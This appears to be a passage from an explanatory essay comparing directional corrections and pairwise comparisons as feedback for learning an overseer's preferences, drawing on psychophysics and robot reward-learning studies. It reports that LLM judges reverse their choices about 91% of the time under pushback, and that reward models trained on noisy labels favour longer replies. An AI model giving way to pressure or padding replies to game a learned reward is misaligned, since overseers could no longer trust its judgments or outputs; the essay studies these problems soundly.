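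They could also print a word count beside each reply. This would remove the noise in perceived length, so a pair of replies 20 words apart would be as informative as one much further apart, and corrections would be as precise as comparisons. If the randomness instead comes from the overseer's feelings about the replies, which is one reading of the Bradley–Terry model, the word counts should make little difference.

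Computer scientists have proposed other rules. *Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features* (2019) concerns a search engine that repeatedly shows two objects and asks which is closer to the one the user wants. It criticises earlier models for favouring distant pairs and proposes one in which the answer depends only on where the boundary between the objects lies, so the gap between them would not matter even for close pairs. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) lists both kinds of rule and adds one in which answers become noisier again when the gap is very wide, on the grounds that people are most confident when the items are some ideal distance apart.

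The choice of model affects what an overseer has to read. An assistant that used the Bradley–Terry formula to choose the most informative question would offer the widest pair it could, perhaps replies of 10 and 390 words. If one of the other models is right, the assistant would gain nothing from the extra width, and the overseer would have to read two useless replies.

### What each answer leaves out

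Directional corrections and pairwise comparisons are no longer interchangeable when more than one quality matters. Suppose the overseer wants 200 words at formality level 3, on a scale from 1 to 10. Reply A has 220 words at level 6, and reply B has 280 words at level 3. The overseer would correct A with "shorter" and "less formal". These corrections show which qualities to change and in which direction, but they would be the same whether the overseer found the formality mildly irritating or unbearable.

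A choice between A and B does depend on this. Suppose dissatisfaction again grows with the squared distance from the target, and one level of formality counts as much as 20 words. Dissatisfaction is then 20² + 60² = 4,000 with A and 80² = 6,400 with B, so the overseer picks A. If one level counts as much as 30 words, dissatisfaction with A rises to 8,500 and the overseer picks B. An assistant that already knew both targets could conclude from the choice of A that one level counts for less than about 26 words.

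An assistant that did not know the targets could easily misread the same choice. A is the more formal reply, so if formality were the only difference that mattered, choosing A would imply a target above level 4.5. The target is actually 3, and the overseer picked A despite its formality, but the assistant cannot tell this from the choice alone. Real outputs also differ in many more than two ways, so the overseer may have picked A for another reason, such as its opening joke.

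Developers can avoid this by building pairs that differ in only one quality, which makes each comparison equivalent to a correction of that quality. But developers then can't learn anything from these pairs about the trade-off between qualities.

The trade-off matters only when the assistant can't reach every target at once, for instance when a full answer takes 300 words but the overseer also wants a short one. The overseer might say "shorter" to the full answer and "more complete" to a 200-word version, and an assistant that obeyed each correction would go back and forth between them. One comparison of the two versions would show which the overseer prefers. Corrections can hint at this too, since an overseer who mentions only one fault probably picks the one that bothers them most, but to use that hint the assistant would need a model of how people decide what to mention.

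### Forced choice and response bias

Experimenters often prefer forced choice because they expect it to remove the effect of response criteria. *Are high-level aftereffects perceptual?* (2015) describes this effect for judgments of single stimuli. A person who says which of two tones was louder can compare the two impressions without needing a cut-off. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* (2014) explains that, in signal detection theory, the smallest difference someone can detect this way does not depend on their criteria, provided they do not favour one of the two intervals.

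People often favour one position in a pairwise comparison. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (2022) calls this position bias and contrasts it with the criterion bias of single-stimulus tasks. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana simulated its effect on staircases in 2020. In one example, the observer had to say which of two displays contained a faint pattern, and an unbiased observer would have been right 83% of the time. The simulated observer answered "second" only on strong evidence, so it was right 98% of the time when the pattern came first and 43% when it came second, an average of 71%. A staircase targeting 83% therefore raised the contrast and overestimated the threshold.

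Running the staircases for two or four times as many reversals narrowed the scatter of the estimates but did not remove the error. When the simulated observers differed at random in sensitivity, bias and indecision, the agreement between their true and estimated thresholds was only 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same researchers then had 20 people compare the lengths of lines with a standard line of 800 pixels. They estimated the true thresholds from separate answers in which people could say that the lines looked equal. The staircase thresholds were almost always higher. For the most affected person, the true threshold was about 18 pixels above the standard, but the staircase estimates were 49 to 76 pixels above the standard, depending on which way the undecided answers went.

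Experimenters can detect position bias by separating the trials by order. In the example with the faint pattern, 98% and 43% correspond to 2.09 and −0.17 standard deviations on the normal curve. Their average is 0.96, which converts back to 83%, the figure for an unbiased observer. This averaging works when the bias is a shifted cut-off, but not when people also guess in undecided cases, because guessing flattens the curves.

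An assistant's developers can similarly correct for position bias without knowing which reply is better, by showing the shorter reply first in some pairs and second in others. If the overseer favours the first reply by the same amount in both orders, the bias cancels at the 50% point, so the estimated target does not move.

Bias that depends on the content of the replies is harder to remove. In a detection task, an observer who cannot see the pattern cannot favour it, so any habit can only produce errors, which the experimenter can count. But an overseer can see which reply is longer. Suppose the overseer can't decide whenever the midpoint of a pair seems within 30 words of the target, and then picks the longer reply because it looks more thorough. The choices split evenly at a midpoint of 230 words, so the assistant's estimate of the target is 30 words too high. Swapping the order of the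 replies doesn't remove this bias, and nobody can mark the choices wrong. Directional corrections would mislead the assistant by the same 30 words if the overseer said "longer" whenever unsure.

Morgan and colleagues describe a laboratory version of this problem. Forced choice protects measurements of sensitivity from response bias, but researchers who use it to find where two stimuli look equal can mistake a habit of favouring one location for a perceptual effect. To prevent this, they add a base level that changes from trial to trial to both stimuli, which makes it hard for the observer to know which answer would imitate the effect. This would not help with an overseer who favours longer replies, because the overseer can see which reply is longer whatever the base length.

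The questions best protected from bias also reveal nothing about the target. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* describes people judging which of two striped patterns tilts further clockwise. Their answers show how finely they can distinguish tilts, but not whether their idea of vertical is itself tilted. Similarly, "Which reply is longer?" has a right answer, but the assistant would learn nothing from it about the preferred length. If the overseer is asked "Which reply is better?" instead, they must compare the replies with a remembered target, so the target's noise and any bias affect the answer again.

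### What unlimited comparisons can add

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that comparisons leave less ambiguity than corrections when a teacher can give unlimited feedback. Their learner is a simulated agent that moves through a grid. The reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as steps taken or contact with lava, and the learner must infer the weights. Each piece of feedback shows that one route is at least as good as another, which rules out every set of weights that ranks them the other way. They measure ambiguity by the volume of the possible weights that remain.

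In the proof, a correction is an improved version of a route the agent has just taken, so both versions start in the same place. A comparison can involve any two routes. Every correction is therefore also a comparison, and weights that satisfy all the comparisons must satisfy all the corrections. Comparisons between routes with different starts can rule out weights that the corrections allow.

The proposition thus compares a set of questions with a subset of it. Larian and colleagues state in their appendix that the two differ in the ambiguity they leave only if there are at least two starting points and corrections do not settle the ranking of some routes that start in different places. If all routes began in one place, every comparison could also be a correction, and both would leave the same ambiguity.

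For a language model, the most natural starting point is the prompt. Preference training usually compares two replies to the same prompt, so those comparisons have the same restriction as the corrections in the proof. Under the proposition, comparisons would have an advantage only if people also ranked replies to different prompts, such as a meeting summary against a birthday poem, and few overseers would find that comparison sensible.

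The proof also requires perfect answers about every available pair. A choice between 199 and 201 words is then as reliable as one between 150 and 250, so close pairs cause no problem. For a single quantity, corrections and comparisons would then both locate the target exactly. The corrections in the proof also carry more information than "shorter", because an improved route shows every feature that changed. A one-word correction leaves out the trade-offs between qualities, whatever the starting point.

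Larian and colleagues compared types of feedback using random questions in one small grid with two features. They gave the learner 1 to 20 pieces of feedback and repeated each condition 100 times. Comparisons left a smaller volume of possible weights than corrections did, however much feedback the learner received. The corrections kept cutting that volume in similar directions and soon added little. Full demonstrations of the best route did better than either, since each one shows that the chosen action beats all the alternatives at every step. The teacher was a program that never made mistakes, so these results reflect the geometry of the questions and don't show how well people answer them.

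Unlimited feedback in one environment may still leave the weights uncertain. Larian and colleagues prove this for cases where a second environment allows differences between routes that the first does not. In their calculations for 200 small layouts, the remaining ambiguity varied widely with the layout. Similarly, an assistant that wrote every reply at formality level 6 could collect any number of comparisons or corrections about length without learning how much formality matters.

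They therefore built a method that first picks informative environments and then picks questions within them. They tested it on two families of 50 grids, holding out 10 from each to see how well the learned rewards transferred. With this method, comparisons no longer had an advantage. Both signals led to optimal or near-optimal behaviour on the held-out grids, and both needed 6.9 environments on average.

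When the teacher instead picked questions at random, the learner gained little from many comparisons in the grids with lava. Touching lava carried by far the largest penalty, but two random routes seldom differed in whether they touched it. Even emergency stops, which only indicate that a route should have ended earlier, worked better there because they tended to happen just before the agent entered the lava. Similarly, two replies that an assistant generates for the same prompt may have nearly the same length. The overseer's choice between them would then give little information about length, but "shorter" would still be a useful answer to either one.

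## Directional corrections and pairwise comparisons: the experiments

Few experimenters have asked the same people for both corrections and comparisons, and nearly all of them worked with robots. Their results mostly favour corrections such as "slower" over choices between two outputs. But these corrections usually specified which quality to change as well as the direction, so the direction alone may not explain the advantage.

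### Telling a robot to keep away from the stove

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, asked ten people to teach a robot arm to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan on the stove. The instructions set those two aims and left the speed to each person's preference. Each person made 20 comparisons, in which they watched two motions and picked one, and 20 corrections, in which they watched one motion and typed a phrase such as "move farther from the stove". Half the people began with comparisons.

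To learn what such phrases mean, the system first trained on pairs of motions, each with a phrase describing how the second motion differed from the first. One network turned each motion into a list of numbers, φ, and another turned the phrase into a list of the same length, ψ. Training made the difference between the two motions point in the same direction as ψ. When a person later corrected a motion, the system computed an imaginary better one:

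φ(improved) = φ(shown) + ψ(phrase)

It then trained its reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, as if the person had compared the two motions and chosen the imaginary one. It also assumed that the person would prefer this motion to those that other phrases would have produced. Someone who mentions the stove could have mentioned speed instead, so moving away from the stove probably matters more to them than speed. With this simple model of which fault people choose to mention, the system can also learn about trade-offs from corrections.

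The phrase acts like a staircase step of nearly fixed size, because training keeps the length of ψ close to 1. Training also keeps motions within about 1 of the origin, so a step covers roughly half the available range. With the same proportions, an assistant whose replies ran from 0 to 400 words would record "shorter" about a 220-word reply as a preference for 20 words over 220. An overseer who wanted 200 words would prefer the 220-word reply. The simulated tests could not reveal this problem, because their reward was a weighted sum of features, in which more speed was either always better or always worse.

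In the experiment with people, questionnaire scores averaged 23.9% higher for language than for comparisons, on questions such as how quickly the robot adapted. Each answer took 11.3% less time with language, including typing. Participants rated the robot's best motion after every five answers, and these ratings were significantly higher overall with language. Nine of the ten participants found language time-efficient, while one found comparisons time-efficient. But more participants found comparisons convenient (eight) than language (six).

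Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of answers, 20 of each kind. Each comparison involved two motions, so participants watched 20 motions for the corrections and 40 for the comparisons. Matching time instead would have changed little, since 20 corrections took about as long as 18 comparisons. Matching the number of motions would have left only ten comparisons against 20 corrections.

The result does not show that a direction alone is better than a choice. A phrase that names one of three features and a direction can convey six messages, or up to 2.6 bits, while a choice between two motions conveys at most one bit. An overseer who can say only "shorter" or "longer" is also limited to one bit. The participants had practised typing corrections in an earlier exercise, which may have helped the language method. The scores measured how satisfied people were, not how close the robot came to a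 known target.

In simulations of that earlier exercise, the robot followed each phrase and kept no record of the previous ones. Its motions improved but never matched the best available, and Yang and colleagues suggest it may have been looping between good motions. The reward model avoids this because it learns from the whole history of phrases.

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, extended the method by choosing which motion to show. They select a motion for which the system can't predict the person's phrase but the person would answer confidently. In a study with ten people, this raised questionnaire scores by 8.31% compared with showing motions at random. When there is a single quantity and the system already knows its target roughly, the rule in effect selects a motion at the best estimate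 of the target, which is also where a staircase concentrates its trials.

### Comparing one quality at a time

A comparison can also be about a single quality. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed people two robot attempts at a task. People listed the qualities that mattered to them, such as speed or hygiene, and said which attempt was better on each. The researchers compared this method with asking for one overall preference, first with the same number of pairs and then with the same number of answers. Each score in the table is an average over three simulated training runs.

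| Simulated task | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, same number of answers | Preference for each quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put two objects in the right containers (success rate) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly (throughput) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 1.19 |
| Same robot, redirected to the left-hand peg (throughput) | 0.78 | 0.74 | 1.24 |

The difference in the container task is within the margin of error, but the advantage in the peg tasks is large. On four real tasks, the method beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points. In one of them, moving toast to a plate, people gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs, about five per pair. Answers about separate qualities were about 50% faster to collect than overall preferences, because people watched each pair once and then answered several questions about it.

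The robot also needed a training method that could use the extra detail. When Torne and colleagues averaged the scores for the separate qualities and trained the robot differently, its success rate in the container task was only 0.18. An assistant that collected separate answers about length and formality might similarly waste them if it combined them into a single score too early.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) kept the overall choice but added a reason, such as "completes the task faster". Their system treats the reason as a direction and gives less weight to differences unrelated to it. Reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of other methods when conditions changed after training. Similarly, if an overseer picked the more formal of two replies because of its opening joke, an assistant could learn that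 from a stated reason.

### How tiring the answers are

How much effort an answer takes depends on the form of the correction. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people with paralysis evaluated 18 settings for an assistive robot. Comparing every pair required 153 choices, but participants completed only about 41 before the 30-minute limit and became severely tired. They could instead comment freely on the robot's performance, in 4 to 226 words. The comparison method was unusually demanding, though, since 17 reliable choices would have been enough to find the best setting.

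Correcting a robot by hand can take much more physical effort than choosing between motions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares workload ratings from two groups of 12 people. Those who guided a robot's arm by hand rated physical demand at 31.7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who chose between motions. The researchers found no evidence that choosing took more mental effort.

Verbal feedback does not always help the learner either. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025), five people tried to get a four-legged robot to walk in ways they had described, such as "playful" or "nervous". When they gave a language-based system further verbal feedback, they preferred the new gait to the old one only 40% of the time. A method that started from their description and then had them rank candidate gaits did better. The researchers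 suggest that giving accurate verbal feedback can be more work than ranking. Few people could say which joint should move more to make a walk look playful, whereas "shorter" is easy to say and carry out.

### Six kinds of feedback from simulated teachers

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used simulated teachers to compare six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. They generated 10,000 items of each kind. For a comparison, the teacher said which of two short clips had earned more reward. For a correction, an expert program supplied a better clip from the same starting point, which is far more informative than a directional correction such as "faster". The other kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, demonstrations, descriptions of how good a type of situation was, and preferences between two such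 descriptions.

Descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally produced the best agents, although the ranking varied between environments. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, so the study does not support treating comparisons as the default. It also does not show a general advantage for corrections. In the walking tasks, rewards learned from corrections agreed less well with the true reward than those learned from comparisons. But agreement with the true reward was only weakly related to performance, so this difference does not show which agents performed better.

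Noise reduced accuracy more for rewards learned from comparisons and ratings than for those learned from descriptions. For corrections, moderate noise also harmed the learned reward but sometimes improved the agent. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the model from relying too heavily on small differences between clips. Their noise mostly reversed choices between clips of similar quality, so it resembles a large spread more than lapses, which affect easy and hard choices alike.

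The learner treated both kinds of feedback as Bradley–Terry pairs, counting a correction as a preference for the expert's clip over the original, so the two differed mainly in which pairs the learner saw. Equal numbers of items also do not mean equal effort, since a person can pick a clip in seconds but would take much longer to produce a better one.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Most preference training chooses its pairs at random, much as early psychophysicists tested many levels far from the threshold. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated a judge who compared 100 items with hidden quality scores. Their best method worked in rounds, like a chess tournament, and favoured pairs with a high value of

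p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the first item wins. The value is highest when p is one half. The method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley–Terry model trained on random pairs needed more than 17,500 to estimate the scores better, so the tournament saved about 86%.

Fisher information on a logistic curve follows the same expression, so the rule corresponds to placing trials near the 50% point. But this probably explains only part of the saving. The simulation's stated odds give a 400-point lead about a 90% chance of winning. With those odds and the simulation's spread of scores, a random pair carries about two thirds as much information as an evenly matched one, so matching the items should save at most about a third of the comparisons. This estimate ignores ties, which the simulation allowed. The rest of the saving presumably comes from other differences between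 the methods, such as how they turned wins into scores.

The rule also suits ranking better than finding a target. If an overseer wants 200 words, a pair of 190 and 210 words is as evenly matched as a pair of 150 and 250, so p(1 − p) is the same for both. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the wider pair gives 25 times as much information about the target, so an assistant looking for a preferred length cannot rely on p(1 − p) alone.

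### Choices that people do not recognise

People's preferences are also likely to be weakest on evenly matched pairs. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if their stated preference was reversed. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better reply in each pair. After ten of the choices, they had to explain their decision while looking at a single reply labelled as their choice. Four times out of ten, it was actually the reply they had rejected.

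People objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people never objected. In 42 of the other 182 trials, people justified the swapped reply by referring to its content. In 69, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and in 71 their reasons were too vague to match to either reply. Some people therefore seem to have kept their original preference without noticing, or at least without mentioning, that the screen showed the wrong reply.

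This means that asking people to explain their choices is a poor way to catch recording errors. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because nobody swaps the replies in ordinary labelling. Language models used as judges had a different weakness. Nine of the fifteen that Wu tested almost always noticed a calm misstatement of their choice. But when the experimenter disagreed with their choice and asked them to reconsider, a typical model changed it about 91% of the time.

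Wu also measured the effect of reversed labels by training two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on about 160,000 pairs of replies with some labels reversed at random. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies fell by half when 16% of the smaller model's labels were wrong, and when 33% of the larger model's were. Accuracy, the usual measure of how often a model scores the preferred reply higher, changed little. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

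For example, suppose people prefer reply A to reply B 90% of the time. If 16% of labels are reversed, A wins 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16, or 77% of the time. The log-odds fall by nearly half, from 2.2 to 1.2, but A still wins more often than B, much as random lapses leave the 50% point unchanged.

Errors did more harm in close cases. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu argues that swaps are most likely to go unnoticed in close cases, but the evidence comes from the language-model judges, not the human participants. When half of all labels were wrong, and so carried no information about preference, the smaller model still tended to rank longer replies higher (rank correlation 0.39). Using this model to choose the best of up to 64 replies was no better than choosing at random,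 but the scores it gave its chosen replies kept rising as the number of replies grew. An assistant that learned from noisy comparisons might therefore write longer replies even if its overseer had never asked for them.

### Would people notice a reversed correction?

None of these studies reversed a directional correction, so we can only infer whether people would notice. An overseer who had asked for a shorter reply would probably notice if an assistant showed a 400-word reply and said, "You asked for this to be longer." The overseer could see the reply and would only have to check its length. In Wu's experiment, by contrast, people had to remember a reply that was no longer on the screen.

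The overseer is less likely to notice a reversed correction near the target. At 210 words, the overseer, whose target is 200 words, says "shorter" 62% of the time and "longer" 38% of the time, so either correction could seem familiar. The closest evidence comes from earlier experiments in which researchers reversed people's stated positions on contested moral and political issues. According to Wu, people noticed at the time in 33% to 50% of cases. This was a higher rate than among Wu's participants, perhaps because people in the earlier experiments had stronger opinions.

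If the assistant acts on a reversed correction immediately, the next reply also moves the wrong way, so the overseer can see the error and correct it. This protection is weaker when steps are small, and it disappears if the assistant stores corrections for later training. An annotator may never see any effect of a reversed label in a training set.

Repeating the mistake to the overseer could also change what the overseer prefers. Wu cites experiments in which reversed choices between faces influenced people's later choices. If an assistant wrongly told the overseer, "You prefer longer replies," the overseer might start to agree, and the target would move towards the error. An experimenter could test this by reversing a few corrections at different distances from the target, then measuring the target again.

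### The missing comparison

*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) comes closest to a direct test of the two signals on one quantity. Three people walked in a motorised leg frame for 20 trials with different step lengths. After each trial they said whether they preferred it to the previous one, and they could also ask for a longer, shorter, slightly longer or slightly shorter step. The system found a fairly narrow range of preferred lengths after five trials, but it pooled the two kinds of answer, so the result does not show which was more useful. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) extended the method to six features of the gait and again pooled the answers.

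Comparing each trial with the one before also reduces the number of outputs people need to experience. Twenty trials give 19 comparisons, so comparisons require hardly any more outputs than corrections do. However, people have to remember the previous trial, and the researchers found that users had difficulty remembering more than two trials.

The exoskeleton researchers could not measure how far either signal was from the right answer, because only the walkers could judge what was comfortable. Other experimenters have fixed the target in advance but used only one signal. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections until a robot's motion matched a goal shown beside it. In *CRED* (2026), people chose between pairs of motions, and the researchers checked the learned reward against a known one. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*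 (2024) comes closer to testing both. Participants learned a formula for how tasty imaginary mushrooms were, then compared mushrooms as a whole or feature by feature, but did not ask for more or less of a feature.

In none of these experiments did the same people use both corrections and comparisons to adjust the same quantity towards a target that the experimenter knew independently of their answers. For reply length, the experimenter could assign a target such as 200 words, have people give corrections in some sessions and comparisons in others, and measure the error of each estimate in words. The results should be reported per answer, per minute and per reply read, because which signal does better can depend on the measure.

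Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If perception and memory contribute equal noise, 100 comparisons should in theory be worth about 133 corrections. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take roughly 390 independent estimates of the target from each signal, for example from 20 people who each worked towards 20 different targets. Per reply read, corrections should in theory be more informative than comparisons, and the difference should be larger, so about 190 estimates from each signal would be enough.
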